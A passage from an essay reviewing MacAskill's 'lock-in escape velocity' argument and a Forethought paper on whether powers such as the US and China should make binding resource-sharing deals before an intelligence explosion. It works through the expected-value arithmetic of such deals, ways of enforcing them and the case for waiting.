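An agent might not need permanent control at the outset. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure its power for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Unlike Eve's commitment, its hold on power becomes more reliable over time. If it has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, it has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting through twenty stages, which is more than ten million years. If it faced a 5 per cent risk in every decade instead, it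 would have almost no chance of lasting even 2,000 years.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. His historical examples, such as Pope Innocent III's crusade that helped to wipe out the Cathars, show that rulers often try to entrench themselves, but not that anyone can succeed for a million years. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but argues that it could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably.

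I find the argument that such commitments are possible more convincing than any estimate of how likely they are. But even a modest chance of them makes it important which commitments people make early and how much they know at the time.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Many people think humanity should put off long-lasting decisions until it knows more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for exceptions, because some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. For example, you can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. The pact between the farmer and its neighbour is one of these deals.

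The paper's main example concerns the United States and China shortly before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI might advance extremely quickly. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Suppose that each values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. The race is then worth

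0.5 × log₁₀ 10,000 + 0.5 × log₁₀ 1 = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

A sure 100 units has the same value, since log₁₀ 100 = 2. If the two powers agree to share, each gets 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

The gain depends heavily on the logarithm. A power that valued every unit equally would consider the race worth 5,000.5 units and narrowly prefer it to sharing. The two powers also have to agree roughly on the odds, because neither would want to share if each were sure it would win.

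If a power has probability p of winning, the race is worth 10^(4p) units to it and 10^(4(1 − p)) units to its rival. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives as much as the race is worth to it.

| Leader's chance of winning | Worth of the race to the leader | Worth of the race to the rival | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
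| 90% | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

Waiting for news tends to shrink the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one of the powers, equally likely to be either, will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,020 whichever power is ahead. Forethought shows that the expected surplus never rises with delay, whatever the starting odds. Powers that update correctly can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction, and a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it. A power that is already ahead might want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share to sign now.

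In the race, the powers have a reason to commit early, because what they learn later can remove one side's reason to agree. This reverses the usual argument for keeping options open, which applied to the settler in the valley, who needed nobody's consent.

Individuals could make similar deals. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if society becomes rich and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Annie values every unit equally, while Bob values his units by their logarithm. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in the rich world and she gives him 8 in the poor one, her expected holdings rise from 55 to 66. The value of the gamble to Bob rises from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to about 35.5.

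People could also trade on moral questions. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case her resources could do 100 times as much good. She could agree to give up resources if the theory is false in exchange for more if it is true, with an AI system that both sides trust deciding which it is. However great the moral stakes, this trade can't increase her expected impact more than about tenfold, because the limit is one divided by the probability that the theory is correct.

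### Holding the winner to the deal

An even split is worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, to each power, and racing is worth 4p to the leading power. The leading power therefore prefers to race, and wouldn't sign an agreement to share equally, if p is above 3.70/4, or about 92 per cent.

We can use the same figure to work out when a power that has already signed would want to leave. Suppose that its chance of winning rises to 95 per cent and that breaking the agreement would restart the race. Racing is now worth 6,310 units to it and sharing 5,000, so by its present beliefs it should break the deal. A power certain to win would give up half of everything by keeping the deal. The rival can foresee this before it signs.

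The leading power is then in the position of the farmer whose land has held. If its rival agreed only because it correctly predicted that the power would share even after pulling ahead, an updateless power will share whatever the odds were. An updateful power needs something to hold it to the agreement, and reputation and sanctions won't be enough, because they matter little to a power that can take nearly everything.

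Forethought considers several ways to enforce the deal:

- *Growing in step.* Each power expands at an agreed pace and punishes small violations by the other. This requires that each can see what the other is doing, that no single violation can be decisive, and that both care enough about the future.
- *Automatic enforcement.* Each power gives AI systems the authority to retaliate, or to damage the power itself if it breaks the deal. The other side would have to verify that these systems work as described.
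- *A joint enforcer.* The two build a military force under AI systems that uphold the agreement. Such a force would be an enormous prize for anyone who could capture it.
- *Merging.* The powers combine functions until neither can easily manage without the other, as European states did with trade and currency.

Balanced growth resembles past arms control, in which satellites and inspectors let the United States and the Soviet Union check on each other. It could fail if one side can develop a decisive technology in secret. Automatic retaliation would take the decision away from a government that no longer sees any point in carrying out its threat, but the system would have to avoid mistakes for as long as the agreement lasts. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over a thousand years is 63 per cent.

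The powers could reduce the risk of committing to bad terms by agreeing for only twenty years at a time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But a power that has become the stronger one by the review will demand more, and if both powers expect this, they may race to become stronger. The agreement can then break down backward from its last year, as each side expects the other to defect in the year that follows. This happened to the ten-year grain pact.

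Forethought is unsure whether such a deal could work, but is more hopeful than not. A reader of the shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objects that powerful parties have often broken their agreements. The proposed enforcers might prevent this, but nobody has tested them, and the powers would have to rely on them just when the reward for cheating was greatest.

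Courts can enforce private contracts, but in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If governments auction future resources such as rights to sunlight or stars, people can put their present wealth in escrow and use the winnings to bid. If governments give those resources away instead, today's wealth may be too small to matter, and the largest deals would depend on promises that courts might not enforce.

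### The case for waiting

The strongest objection to early deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough. Most societies don't let children sign long-term contracts, because children may not understand what they are giving up. Adults facing an intelligence explosion could be in a similar position. Somebody might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have now, and later discover many uses for those resources. If human labour is no longer worth much, they may never earn the wealth back.

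Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is a warning. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

Forethought suggests letting people make early deals only if they show that they understand them, and capping how much they can stake, perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap limits the damage from a bad decision without anyone having to judge which decisions are bad.

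The parties could also agree to cancel a deal if some future AI system finds that the deal was badly conceived. If this clause let a power leave because it had pulled ahead, the deal would be worthless, since its purpose is for whichever side pulls ahead to share. So the clause should apply only if a party made a serious mistake given what it could have known when it signed. An open-minded updateless agent similarly distinguishes possibilities it overlooked from bad luck.

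That line will be hard to draw in practice. A power that loses under the agreement has a strong incentive to describe its regret as the discovery of an earlier mistake. A new moral argument could also be a real discovery that nobody could have made at the time, and it isn't obvious whether it should count. Forethought leaves open who should decide and by what standard.

A short delay needn't destroy the deal, because both powers still prefer an even split to racing as long as neither's chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. But once the leading power's chance reaches 90 per cent, it will accept nothing below 3,980 units, while its rival would accept as few as 3. A rival that waits until then may still get an agreement, but it can no longer count on an equal share.

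Forethought favours allowing a few early deals with safeguards, and considers power-sharing between major states the most promising kind, though also the hardest to achieve. The numbers support such deals only for parties that would much rather have a secure share than gamble for everything. They don't support binding people to a particular view of how to use what they receive. Forethought suggests that early deals could settle who owns future resources but leave their use open, so the owners can still act on what they learn.
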